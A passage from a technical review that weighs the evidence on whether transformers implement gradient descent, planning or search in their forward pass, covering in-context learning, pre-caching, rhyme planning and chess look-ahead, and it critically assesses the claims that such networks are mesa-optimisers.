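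The construction also fails Flint's test of recovery after a disturbance. Suppose the first layer has moved the prediction for the query from 0 to 6, and an experimenter resets it to 0. Gradient descent, with its rule reset to zero, would start again from the original examples and eventually reach 12. The constructed network has already subtracted the first step from the examples, so its later layers add only the remaining 6, and the prediction stops at 6. The network follows the same path as gradient descent when nobody interferes, but it does not correct errors in its own answer. Whether trained deep networks behave the same way is still unknown, but experimenters could test it directly.

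Under the 2019 definition by Hubinger and colleagues, nostalgebraist has the stronger case. The constructed network holds the individual errors but never computes the sum of their squares, and it does not compare candidate rules. The closed formula is even less like a search. These networks fit models to their prompts, which is a well-supported form of inner optimisation, but calling them mesa-optimisers suggests more than the experiments show.

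On regression prompts, however, the sequence-trained networks show a small version of the problem behind the worry about mesa-optimisers. Training rewarded them for fitting every pair of neighbouring tokens, which was right for the sequences. On regression prompts they still fitted every pair, including the meaningless ones, and so did worse on the task. As in the red-door example, they competently pursued an objective that training had not distinguished from the one the user wanted. A fixed rule is enough to explain this, so it is not evidence that the networks represent a goal.

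## Tests of gradient descent in pretrained language models

The transformers that learned gradient descent were trained on regression problems or on sequences from simple dynamical systems. Language models are trained on ordinary text, but they also often do better at a task when the prompt contains examples. For instance, after a few film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", a language model usually labels the next review more accurately. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argued that this in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning. They claimed that the forward pass has much the same effect as a few steps of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples.

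Dai and colleagues' account goes well beyond the regression results, in which the gradient belongs to a small linear rule and has a simple formula. In their account, the gradient is that of the language model itself, and computing it normally takes a separate backward pass through all the layers.

### Attention written as a weight update

Dai and colleagues begin by dropping the softmax and the scale factor from attention. Write $x'_i$ for the representations of the example tokens and $q$ for the query at the last token. The head's output is then

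$$W_{\text{zero}}\,q + \sum_i (W_V x'_i)(W_K x'_i)^\top q = (W_{\text{zero}} + \Delta W)\,q ,$$

where $W_{\text{zero}}$ collects what the head would compute from the rest of the prompt without any examples. The examples add a sum of outer products to this matrix. In the dual form, gradient descent adds the same kind of sum to a weight matrix, so Dai and colleagues call the values $W_V x'_i$ "meta-gradients".

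The algebra does not require these values to be the gradients of a useful loss. An example token with the key (1, 0) and the value (3, 5) contributes the same outer product as a gradient step of size 1 with gradient (−3, −5). If the value were (−3, −5), the matching gradient would be (3, 5). Every linear attention head therefore counts as performing gradient descent, whatever its weights. In the regression construction, however, the value is a prediction error, which identifies the loss that the step reduces.

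*Brewing Knowledge in Context* (2025) presents a later lemma that equates the output of softmax attention with the prediction of a reference model after one gradient step. Keeping the softmax removes the approximation, but the objection still applies because this lemma also holds for any key, query and value matrices.

### How similar the two processes are

Dai and colleagues also compared in-context learning with real fine-tuning, using GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and six classification tasks, such as judging sentiment or sorting news by topic. The fine-tuning changed only the key and value matrices and made one pass through the same examples as in the prompt (at most 32). They list the shared examples, their shared order and the restriction to keys and values among the properties common to both processes, but they chose these when designing the experiment.

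| Average over six tasks | GPT 1.3B | GPT 2.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning's corrections that in-context learning also made | 85.6% | 89.4% |
| Cosine between the changes to attention outputs | 0.186 | 0.225 |
| Cosine between attention weights, before fine-tuning | 0.338 | 0.355 |
| Cosine between attention weights, after fine-tuning | 0.442 | 0.434 |
| Rank correlation of attention to the example tokens | 0.193 | 0.214 |

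Random changes to the outputs and random attention to the examples scored about zero.

The high percentages in the first row are less impressive than they look. On one sentiment task, the smaller model's accuracy was 70.5% without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt. In-context learning therefore corrected at least 75% of the model's original mistakes. Even if fine-tuning had corrected mistakes at random, in-context learning would have corrected about 75% of the same ones. The 19-point accuracy gap between fine-tuning and in-context learning is also hard to explain if the two processes are nearly the same.

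Random changes are also a weak baseline for the cosines, because a random change rarely improves a model, whereas fine-tuning and in-context learning both do. Two changes that push a model toward the right label will probably point in somewhat similar directions, whatever produced them. By the measured cosines, the changes are still 77 to 79 degrees apart.

As further support, Dai and colleagues applied momentum, a technique used with gradient descent, to attention. They trained a model with 350 million parameters, adding a running average of earlier value vectors to the output of attention. Its average accuracy with examples in the prompt was 54.7%, compared with 51.9% without the running average. However, the running average also gives recent tokens more influence, which they note was already known to help language models.

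### Untrained networks score about as well

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated these comparisons on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found a fault in the measure for attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output to length 1 before computing the changes, which can make unrelated changes look similar. Suppose the output without examples is $z$, with length 1, and in-context learning adds $r$ while fine-tuning adds $r'$, both of length $\sqrt{3}$ and at right angles to $z$ and to each other. The cosine between $r$ and $r'$ is 0. After scaling, the changes become $(r-z)/2$ and $(r'-z)/2$, which both contain $-z/2$, and their cosine is 0.25. Without the scaling, the average similarity across the six tasks fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

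Deutch and colleagues then applied the measures to a network with random weights. This network cannot learn in context, so any similarity it shows cannot come from a learned optimiser. On the five tasks they report, the cosine similarity between changes to attention outputs averaged about 0.09 for both the trained and untrained networks.

The evidence from attention weights is more mixed than their summary, which says untrained models score at least as well as trained ones. When they compared changes in the attention weights, the trained network scored 0.22 on average and the untrained one 0.15, although the untrained one did slightly better on two of the five tasks. Training may therefore add some similarity in where the model attends.

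There is also a structural reason to doubt a close match. In ordinary fine-tuning, the update to layer 5 depends on what all later layers do with its output, but during a forward pass, layer 5 has no information from later layers. Deutch and colleagues tried a version of fine-tuning that avoids this problem by giving each layer its own loss, computed with the logit lens. This raised the similarity of the output changes from 0.102 to 0.167, and that of the attention changes from 0.267 to 0.336. They caution that the new version also makes larger updates, which might explain the improvement.

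A transformer could in principle get around the restriction. Deutch and colleagues cite a 2023 construction by Panigrahi and others in which one transformer runs the backward pass of a smaller one within its own forward pass, but they knew of no evidence that real models do this.

### Whether pretrained weights fit the construction

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating the claim that some transformer weights can carry out gradient descent with the claim that pretraining produces such weights. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) separate the two in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* The regression experiments support the first claim but provide little evidence about the second, because their networks were trained directly on the task they were later tested on.

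Shen and colleagues compared the regression construction with the weights of LLaMA-7B, whose token vectors have 4,096 entries. If an example's input and output each took up that many entries, more than 99.99% of the entries in the construction's key and query matrices would be zero, as would about 75% of those in its value matrix. Far fewer of LLaMA's weights are close to zero.

This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the number of zeros depends on the choice of coordinates. Take a matrix that keeps the first entry of a vector and discards the second, and turn the coordinates by 45 degrees:

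$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new matrix has no zeros but still discards one direction completely. We have no particular reason to expect a language model to store an example's input and output in separate entries, so a better test would be whether its keys and queries do not depend on the directions that carry the output.

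Shen and colleagues also ask how a model with fixed weights could divide by the number of examples, as the construction does. Softmax could partly explain this, since attention weights add up to one and each example's share tends to shrink as more are added. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-J's in-context accuracy hardly changed between training steps 310,000 and 380,000, although the model's weights kept changing. In-context learning therefore doesn't depend on one exact setting of the weights, but many settings could implement the same algorithm.

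### The order of the examples

Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradients of all the examples, so their order makes no difference, but the order of examples in a prompt does affect a language model's output. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight labelled news items in ten different orders and measured how much the probability of each token in the vocabulary varied. The probabilities varied much more with in-context learning than with fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning optimiser processed the examples in sequence. Qwen-7B and GPT-J behaved similarly.

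These results rule out gradient descent on an equally weighted batch, but some other kinds of gradient descent also depend on the order of the examples. One kind updates its guess after each example. If it fits the rule y = wx by minimising half the squared error, starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.5, the contradictory examples (1, 3) and (1, 5) give w = 3.25 in that order and w = 2.75 in reverse.

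| Method | Rule if (1, 5) comes last | Rule if (1, 3) comes last |
|---|---|---|
| One batch step, equal weights | 2 | 2 |
| One example at a time | 3.25 | 2.75 |
| One batch step, last example weighted 3 to 1 | 2.25 | 1.75 |

Deutch and colleagues make this reply for the version of gradient descent that takes one example at a time, which Dai and colleagues had used. Shen and colleagues tested sequential optimisers, but ran them for 200 passes through the examples and measured the results every 20 passes. The effect of example order shrank over this training. A causal transformer reads its prompt only once, so the fairer comparison is with a single pass using larger steps.

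Versions of gradient descent that weight the examples unequally are also compatible with order effects, but if researchers can choose the weights after seeing those effects, some set of weights will fit almost any result. To test such a version, a researcher would have to estimate the weights from some orderings of the examples and use them to predict the model's answers for other orderings.

### Three comparisons of the output

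Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on one to eight examples from each of four tasks and compared its outputs with those of in-context learning. In some runs they trained the whole model. In others they trained only the value matrix of one middle or late layer, in case the forward pass optimises a small model stored there. They used three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of cases in which the right label is the most probable token in the whole vocabulary.
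- Token overlap is the share of the ten most probable tokens that two outputs have in common.
- Overlap cosine similarity also takes account of the probabilities of the shared tokens.

With $O$ for the set of shared tokens and $p$ and $p'$ for the two sets of probabilities, the last measure is

$$\frac{\sum_{t\in O} p(t)\,p'(t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t\in O} p(t)^2\;\sum_{t\in O} p'(t)^2\;(10-|O|)}} ,$$

where the final factor becomes 1 if all ten tokens are shared. Two outputs with just one token in common always score 1/3, however different its probabilities are.

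In-context learning was more accurate than fine-tuning in most settings. On both overlap measures, its outputs for different orders of the same examples were closer to each other than to those of any fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning reached 36% to 49% accuracy with eight examples, depending on the task, and needed 512 to reach 65% to 75%. The gap was about the same for models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

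The accuracy results are strong evidence against ordinary fine-tuning as an explanation. The overlap results are weaker evidence. Shen and colleagues found that fine-tuned models also had little overlap with each other when they were trained with different learning rates or numbers of passes, so low overlap alone does not rule out gradient descent. They also acknowledge that they could not search every part of the network for a small implicit model, so one spread over several layers remains possible.

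### Context as a change of weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) later proved that a forward pass with examples in the prompt gives exactly the same output as a pass without them but with different feed-forward weights. The theorem does not require linear attention or a particular kind of prompt. For example, suppose a layer multiplies its input by 5 and the examples raise that input from 2 to 3, so the output rises from 10 to 15. Keeping the input at 2 and changing the weight to 7.5 also gives 15.

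For vectors, let $a$ be the output of attention without the examples and $a+\delta$ its output with them. The smallest change to the weights $W$ that has the same effect is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2},$$

a matrix of rank one. Blocks that add their output to a running vector also need a change in one bias. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to the design of Gemma, Google's family of open models.

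Adding the prompt's tokens one at a time produces a series of such weight changes, which Dherin and colleagues write as steps of gradient descent. They concede that any series of additions can be written this way if the losses are chosen to match, and they say the result holds for any prompt and for untrained weights. An untrained network processing random tokens would therefore be "learning" in this sense, so the algebraic identity alone only restates the computation.

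Real fine-tuning produces one weight change that applies to every later question, but the change in the theorem depends on the question. If the layer's input for another question is 4, and the examples raise it to 5, the equivalent weight is 6.25, not 7.5.

Dherin and colleagues therefore looked for a single change that would work for many questions. They fitted one to up to 100 sample questions and found that it also approximated the network's answers to new ones. This is much better evidence of learning than the identity, because the attempt could have failed. But the network had only one layer and had been trained on linear regression, where each prompt follows a single linear rule and a reusable change is most likely to exist.

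Their other experiments also used regression. In one, the implicit changes pointed in nearly the same direction as the updates from explicit fine-tuning. In another, they replaced attention with a recurrent layer. The theorem still applied, but the changes no longer settled as examples accumulated. Transformers' skill at in-context learning must therefore depend on something more specific than what the theorem describes.

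### Nearest neighbours or logistic regression

Another approach is to train simple classifiers on the examples in the prompt and check whether they give the same answers as the language model. Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, did this with GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B on six text classification tasks, choosing up to 30 similar examples for each test item. They compared the models with logistic regression, which they used as the gradient descent method, and with a nearest-neighbour vote.

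They conclude that the models behave slightly more like the nearest-neighbour vote. With ten examples, GPT-4o-mini's average agreement over the six tasks was 0.49 with the vote and 0.48 with logistic regression, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These averages rest on only 50 test items per task. With 20 examples, Llama's average agreement was higher with logistic regression (0.61) than with the vote (0.56).

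The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the learning method from the effect of the information it uses. Narnoli and Surdeanu selected the neighbours with a language model's sentence vectors but gave logistic regression only weighted word counts. Every example in the prompt was already a near neighbour, so the vote returned the most common label among them.

Nor are the two methods real opposites, since the first gradient step on a regression prompt also amounts to a similarity-weighted vote.

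The language models' advantage over the classifiers depended on the task. On news topics, all the methods were about 88% accurate and mostly gave the same answers. On film-review sentiment with ten examples, the language models reached 90% to 93%, while the classifiers reached 72% to 73%. Narnoli and Surdeanu suggest that the models rely on what they learned in training when the examples are less relevant. An algorithm that learns only from the prompt cannot explain that advantage.

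In a 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues, unusual examples influenced language models more than common ones did. Both gradient descent and Bayesian updating predict this result. In gradient descent, a surprising example produces a larger error and so a larger gradient, while in Bayesian updating it provides more information.

### Learning from scores

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, tested a different kind of prompt, which contains several of the model's own earlier outputs with a score for each and asks for a better one. They compare this to policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method that changes a model's weights by

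$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla\log p(y_i),$$

where $r_i$ is the score of output $y_i$ and $\bar r$ is the average score. The update makes outputs with above-average scores more likely.

In five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, outputs with higher scores gained more probability. The rank correlations were 0.49 to 0.71 on a reading comprehension task and 0.52 to 0.74 on school mathematics. When Kaneko and Baldwin shuffled the scores, the correlations fell to about zero, so the models were using the scores.

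However, the prompt ended with an instruction to produce a higher-scoring output, and a model that followed it would also favour the better examples. The probability changes shrank roughly in proportion to $1/N$ as the number of examples, $N$, grew. This matches the formula, but it would also happen if attention divided a fixed total among more examples. Kaneko and Baldwin prove that attention can carry out a similar update in a simplified model, but they do not claim that pretrained transformers use that construction.

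### Recognising a task

Examples in a prompt can help a language model without teaching it anything new. After "cheese → fromage" and "bread → pain", it can answer "apple" with "pomme". A small model fitted only to those two pairs could not produce that word. The language model learned the word in pretraining, and the examples only show that the task is translation into French.

Dherin and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which randomising the examples' labels did not drastically reduce accuracy. A classifier fitted to random labels would do no better than chance, so the models must have relied mainly on recognising the task. They also cite later work that found larger models begin to learn from switched labels, which suggests that how much a model learns from its prompt depends on its size.

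*When Context Sticks* (2026) describes Yin and Steinhardt's comparison of two kinds of attention head. Induction heads look for a similar pattern earlier in the text and help continue it. Function-vector heads produce a compact vector that represents the task, and adding this vector in another context can make the model perform the task there. In larger models, learning from examples depended mainly on function-vector heads.

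This matches task recognition well but does not rule out fitting, because such a vector could also store the parameters of a rule that earlier layers worked out from the examples. An experimenter could separate the two with an invented numerical rule that the model could not have met in training. If the model takes a gradient step, changing the answer in one example should move the vector by a predictable distance in a predictable direction.

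## Evidence of computation for later tokens and of search

Clustering and in-context fitting can both be ways of predicting the next token. A language model could also use its forward pass at one token to prepare for much later tokens. The training loss is a sum over every position in a text, and attention lets later positions use earlier token representations. Training therefore strengthens a computation at an early token that lowers the loss many tokens later, even if it doesn't help predict the next token.

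Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, show this by treating the weights at each position as if they were separate. Let $\theta_i$ be the weights at position $i$ and $\ell_j$ the expected loss at position $j$. Training then follows the gradient

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j .$$

The terms with $j=i$ reward predicting the next token, and the terms with $j>i$ reward computation at position $i$ that helps prediction at position $j$. A text of 64 tokens has 64 terms of the first kind and 2,016 of the second. All of them come from the next-token loss, so computation that helps predict later tokens still serves the training objective.

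### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Suppose a text reads "Anna is 12 and her brother is twice her age. He is". A network could work out 24 at the word "age", where the next token is only a full stop, and have the number ready at "He is". Wu and colleagues use the term pre-caching for computing something irrelevant to the current prediction because it may help later, possibly making the current prediction worse. Under their alternative, the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that help now happen to be the ones that help later. For example, a network that represents the topic of ages in order to predict "age" can also more easily predict a number after "He is".

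Wu and colleagues use myopic training to test whether transformers compute features specifically for later tokens. In this method, the loss at each position sends no gradient to the representations at earlier positions. The network can still read those representations, but training never adjusts them to help predict later tokens. If a myopic network predicts as well as an ordinary one, the features learned for predicting the next token are enough for predicting later ones, as the breadcrumbs hypothesis holds.

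They first built a task that calls for pre-caching. At each position $n$ the network receives a random number $x_n$ and a flag, and must output

$$y_n = \begin{cases} \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) & \text{if the flag is on (probability } p),\\ x_n & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The value $\sin(10x_n)$ never helps at position $n$, but a two-layer network does best if its first layer computes it there and its second layer adds up the ten earlier values. With $p=0.01$, there is a 90% chance that the value won't help at any of the next ten positions either. A linear probe could still read it from the ordinary network's first layer, which shows that the network computed it. The ordinary network's error, divided by $p$, was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

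The effect was much smaller in ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained networks of the smallest GPT-2 size on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. The next-token loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A network that could not use earlier tokens at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic network kept about 94% of the benefit of context. The researchers also gave a network the ordinary model's representations of earlier tokens and trained it only to predict the current one. Its loss was 3.26, which suggests that preparing for later tokens raises the ordinary model's loss on the current token by only about 0.02.

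Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in small language models. However, a gap of 0.12 is nearly as large as the improvement Khandelwal and colleagues got from nearest neighbours on other data, so it is not trivial. Pre-caching in these networks seems to use few resources and to be moderately useful.

The gap also grew with size in the Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These runs started from weights produced by ordinary training, so some pre-caching may have survived the myopic training and made the measured gaps too small.

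In the synthetic task, the network computes one fixed function of one number and stores the result. It has no candidates to compare, so even clear pre-caching is not evidence of search.

### Features with no use for the next token

Researchers often find that transformers represent facts about a text that the next prediction does not require. The belief states that Shai and colleagues recovered are one example. It is tempting to explain such features by a further objective inside the network, but Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trace them to the ordinary training gradient. They divide the gradient into three parts for any given token representation:

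- The direct part comes from the next token's loss and passes through the representation.
- The pre-cached part comes from later losses and also passes through it.
- The shared part does not pass through it at all, but changes it because the network uses the same weights at every position.

A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that helps at one position will also appear at positions where it has no use, even without any computation for later tokens.

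Rofin and colleagues tested this on OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on random games of Othello to predict legal moves. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, yet a linear probe can partly recover their contents from the network. They repeated the training run with the same random seed and data order, split every update into the three parts, and measured how far each part moved a feature toward its final form. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, and a positive value means that the part helped build the feature.

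| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For the squares with no immediate use, the direct part made no clear difference. The other two parts, sharing and pre-caching, built the feature, and sharing probably contributed more. This also explains why the network represents these squares less accurately than the others.

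Pre-caching seemed more important in the small language models that Rofin and colleagues trained on TinyStories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a gap six times as large as the one Wu and colleagues found. The two gaps are not comparable, because Wu and colleagues let later losses train the matrices that produce keys and values. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking that signal too, which makes it much harder for attention to learn what to pass on. Grammatical features such as parts of speech developed about equally well with ordinary and myopic training, so the models did not need pre-caching for simple syntax.

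Nobody can afford to retrain a large model for each such analysis, so Rofin and colleagues used a cheaper measure on Gemma 2 2B. They removed one feature at position $i$ and computed the KL divergence $d_j$ between the predictions of token $j$ with and without it. The ratio

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

is high if the feature mainly affects later predictions. Features with very high or very low ratios were more often related to code and other formal text.

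They then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions further ahead. These maps relied less on features with high ratios than on those with low ratios, which Rofin and colleagues regard as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. Pre-caching therefore seems to be separate from the ability to read off future tokens. For instance, a pre-cached feature might record that a bracket is open, which matters later but doesn't identify any particular later token.

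### Representing a later token and searching for one

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. A representation of a later word must cause the model to output that word, which they call forward planning, and must also cause it to choose earlier words that lead up to that word, which they call backward planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of "Austin" at "Texas" might meet the first condition but probably not the second, because "is" would follow anyway. They use these conditions instead of testing whether a probe can predict future tokens, because a probe could do so for a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which requires no planning.

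To search, the network would have to meet both conditions and also compare candidates, for example by how good a line each allows. A model that recalls one suitable word and writes toward it is planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, but it is not searching. Having several words partly active at once is not enough either, because the output head always scores the whole vocabulary.

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest experiment shows planning of this limited kind. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "an" because "accountant" comes after it. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. They used transcoders, which break a feed-forward layer's computation into interpretable features, and found that features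 for "accountant" were already active at "is". Switching such features off made correct uses of "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five where the model had failed made "an" more likely.

These interventions had much weaker effects when Hanna and Ameisen prevented the features from changing any other features. The "accountant" features therefore work partly through separate features that promote "a" or "an". This is good evidence of backward planning one word ahead, but it involves only one candidate. The planning also doesn't require pre-caching, since knowing that "accountant" is coming helps predict the next token.

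### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence of planning over a longer distance comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, with a transcoder of 30 million features. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line.

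When Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model tended to write a line that ended in "habit" and no longer led up to the ending with a comparison. When they also injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the last word changed only if they intervened at the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word in 70% of cases. One poem about moonlight, for example, ended "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

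These experiments satisfy both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. They also come closer to search than the "accountant" case, because two candidates were active together and the model switched to the second when the first was suppressed. But they do not show how the model selected "rabbit". "Carrot" may have made "rabbit" more active by association alone, just as context raises the score of any likely word. Showing search would require evidence that the model assessed what kind of line each word would allow and chose between them on that basis.

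The evidence is also selective. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some features, or the model may not always plan. They say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### How common rhyme planning is

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They computed the average difference between a model's vectors for lines with one rhyme and its vectors for lines with another, and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. This reliably changed the rhyme of the second line and often its wording. For instance, Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead of "Soaring above where true joy will sing".

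To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked each model to fill in the missing word. Every model chose the original rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that implicit planning is universal and present from 1 billion parameters.

That conclusion is too strong, because the intervention worked most consistently at the last word of the first line, and a model that improvises its rhyme also needs the sound of that word. Hanna and Ameisen found such a process in Qwen-3. As the second line nears its end, features for the end of a poetic line make the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme. Changing the sound stored there changes the rhyme even if the model had not planned it at the newline.

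When Hanna and Ameisen steered Qwen-3 toward a new rhyme, the larger models reached it in about 40% of cases. However, the words they wrote before it made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did. The models therefore planned the rhyme in advance but hardly chose the preceding words to lead up to it. In a few couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had features that prepared a short phrase such as "in the night". Planning over a few words could also explain the above-chance result of Maar and colleagues, since "bathed in a golden" already suggests "light".

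A better test of early planning is to intervene at the newline. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) replaced the vector there with one from a poem that had a different rhyme. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) did the same in Gemma 2 2B at every layer at once, using pairs of poems that differed only in the last word before the newline.

| Model | Change at the newline | Lines that took the new ending |
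|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Injected a feature for a final word | 70% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Replaced the vector at one layer | up to 63% |
| Qwen3-32B | Replaced the vector at one layer | close to 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Replaced the vector at one layer | close to 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Replaced the vector at every layer | 0.9% (0.3% without the change) |

Ma and Rui could nevertheless use a linear probe to predict the coming rhyme word from the newline vector in the largest Qwen and Llama models. These models clearly represent information about a future token at a position where they make almost no use of that information. The probe's advantage at the newline over the next position grew with model size. Causal use of the newline did not simply grow with size, since a 27-billion-parameter model relied on it and a 70-billion-parameter model did not.

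In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme information moves from the last word to the newline around layer 30. Five attention heads move this information and account for about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole vector. Ma and Rui did not test whether the model chooses among particular words at that point.

Jacopin also tried to repeat the steering experiment of Lindsey and colleagues on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one set of tests on Gemma 2 2B, injecting a word at the newline made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples but left the rhyme almost unaffected. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", begins with the injected word but still ends in the poem's own rhyme. Jacopin takes this to mean that the original finding applies less widely, not that it is wrong. The negative results may not extend to today's leading models, which are far more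 capable than any in the table.

These models may plan weakly because of how they are trained. The next-token loss does reward planning, because representing the rhyme in advance helps a model predict the words a human poet wrote on the way to it. But during training the model's input is always the poet's text, never its own output, so the words leading up to the rhyme are right even if the model failed to prepare for it, and that failure adds little to the loss. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own output.

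### Look-ahead in a chess network

The most detailed evidence of look-ahead in a transformer comes from a chess network, not a language model. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. It has 109 million parameters and 15 layers, and treats the 64 squares of the board as tokens. Every square can attend to every other, so the network is not causal, and it predicts a move rather than the next token of a text. The engine normally combines the network with an external search program, but they ran it alone, with one forward pass per position.

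They chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should use information about h4 to choose the knight move. To test this, they replaced the vector at one square with the vector from a slightly altered board and measured how much less likely the correct first move became.

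At layer 10, doing this at the square of the third move (h4 in the example, counting each player's turn as a move) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the square of the first move and the square where the boards differed, the most sensitive one in each puzzle gave an average reduction of only 0.55.

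Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often moves information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting that single attention weight to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In other heads, attention follows the way a particular piece moves. Stopping these heads from carrying information about what the piece could do after the third move reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. A simple probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

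The interventions make this much stronger evidence than a probe alone. The network represents a future move, computes some of its consequences and uses them to choose the current move. Under Bush and colleagues' conditions for planning, it forms a plan, appears to evaluate it and acts on it. However, Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several, which they would call search.

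*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* follows up on this question and reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It also gives evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves. That is closer to search, but a network could represent two lines without choosing between them by their value. An experimenter could test this on a position with two promising lines by changing the network's representation of how one or both of them end. If the network compares the lines, it should switch from the first to the second when the first is made bad, and switch back when the second is made even worse.

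Even a network that looks ahead may not play the move it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' analyses on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and argues that learned priors override its look-ahead on those puzzles. Leela also learned from moves that an earlier version had chosen with the help of an external search program. Its training therefore rewarded it for reproducing the results of search, and training on text rewards a language model for this much less directly.

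## Networks built to optimise in their forward pass

Researchers can also build an optimiser into a network rather than look for one in a trained network. They design each layer as a step of a known optimisation algorithm, train the network in the usual way and test how well it predicts.

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) argue in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* that if trained transformers fit small models to their input, a layer that does this fitting exactly should improve them. An improvement would be ambiguous evidence that ordinary transformers do this, because the layer would also help a transformer that could not fit models at all, by supplying the missing ability. A lack of improvement would be just as ambiguous, since ordinary transformers might already fit models well enough. Comparing the designed network with an ordinary one that has the same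 parameter count, memory and computation would be more informative, as would measuring whether the intended objective falls.

### Two energies and a velocity

Zimin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2026), in *YuriiFormer*, describe an ordinary transformer as gradient descent on the sum of two energies. In their account, attention takes a step on the interaction energy of Geshkovski and colleagues, and the feed-forward layer takes a step on an energy with a separate term for each token. They build this second energy from a function $v$ whose slope is the layer's non-linear function $\phi$, so the gradient of $v$ summed over the entries of a token's vector $x$ is $\phi(x)$.

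A real layer computes $W_2\,\phi(W_1x)$. Zimin and colleagues treat $W_1$ as part of a change of coordinates and $W_2$ as a preconditioner. The step would be an exact gradient if $W_2$ were the transpose of $W_1$, but training does not enforce this. For example, if $W_1$ is the identity, $W_2$ rotates vectors by 90 degrees, and $\phi$ leaves positive numbers unchanged, the layer adds $(-x_2, x_1)$ wherever both entries of $x$ are positive. This step cannot be the gradient of any function, because the function would have to increase by 2 around the square with corners (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2), yet return to its starting value. Calling $W_2$ a preconditioner avoids the contradiction only because an unrestricted preconditioner can turn a gradient into any step.

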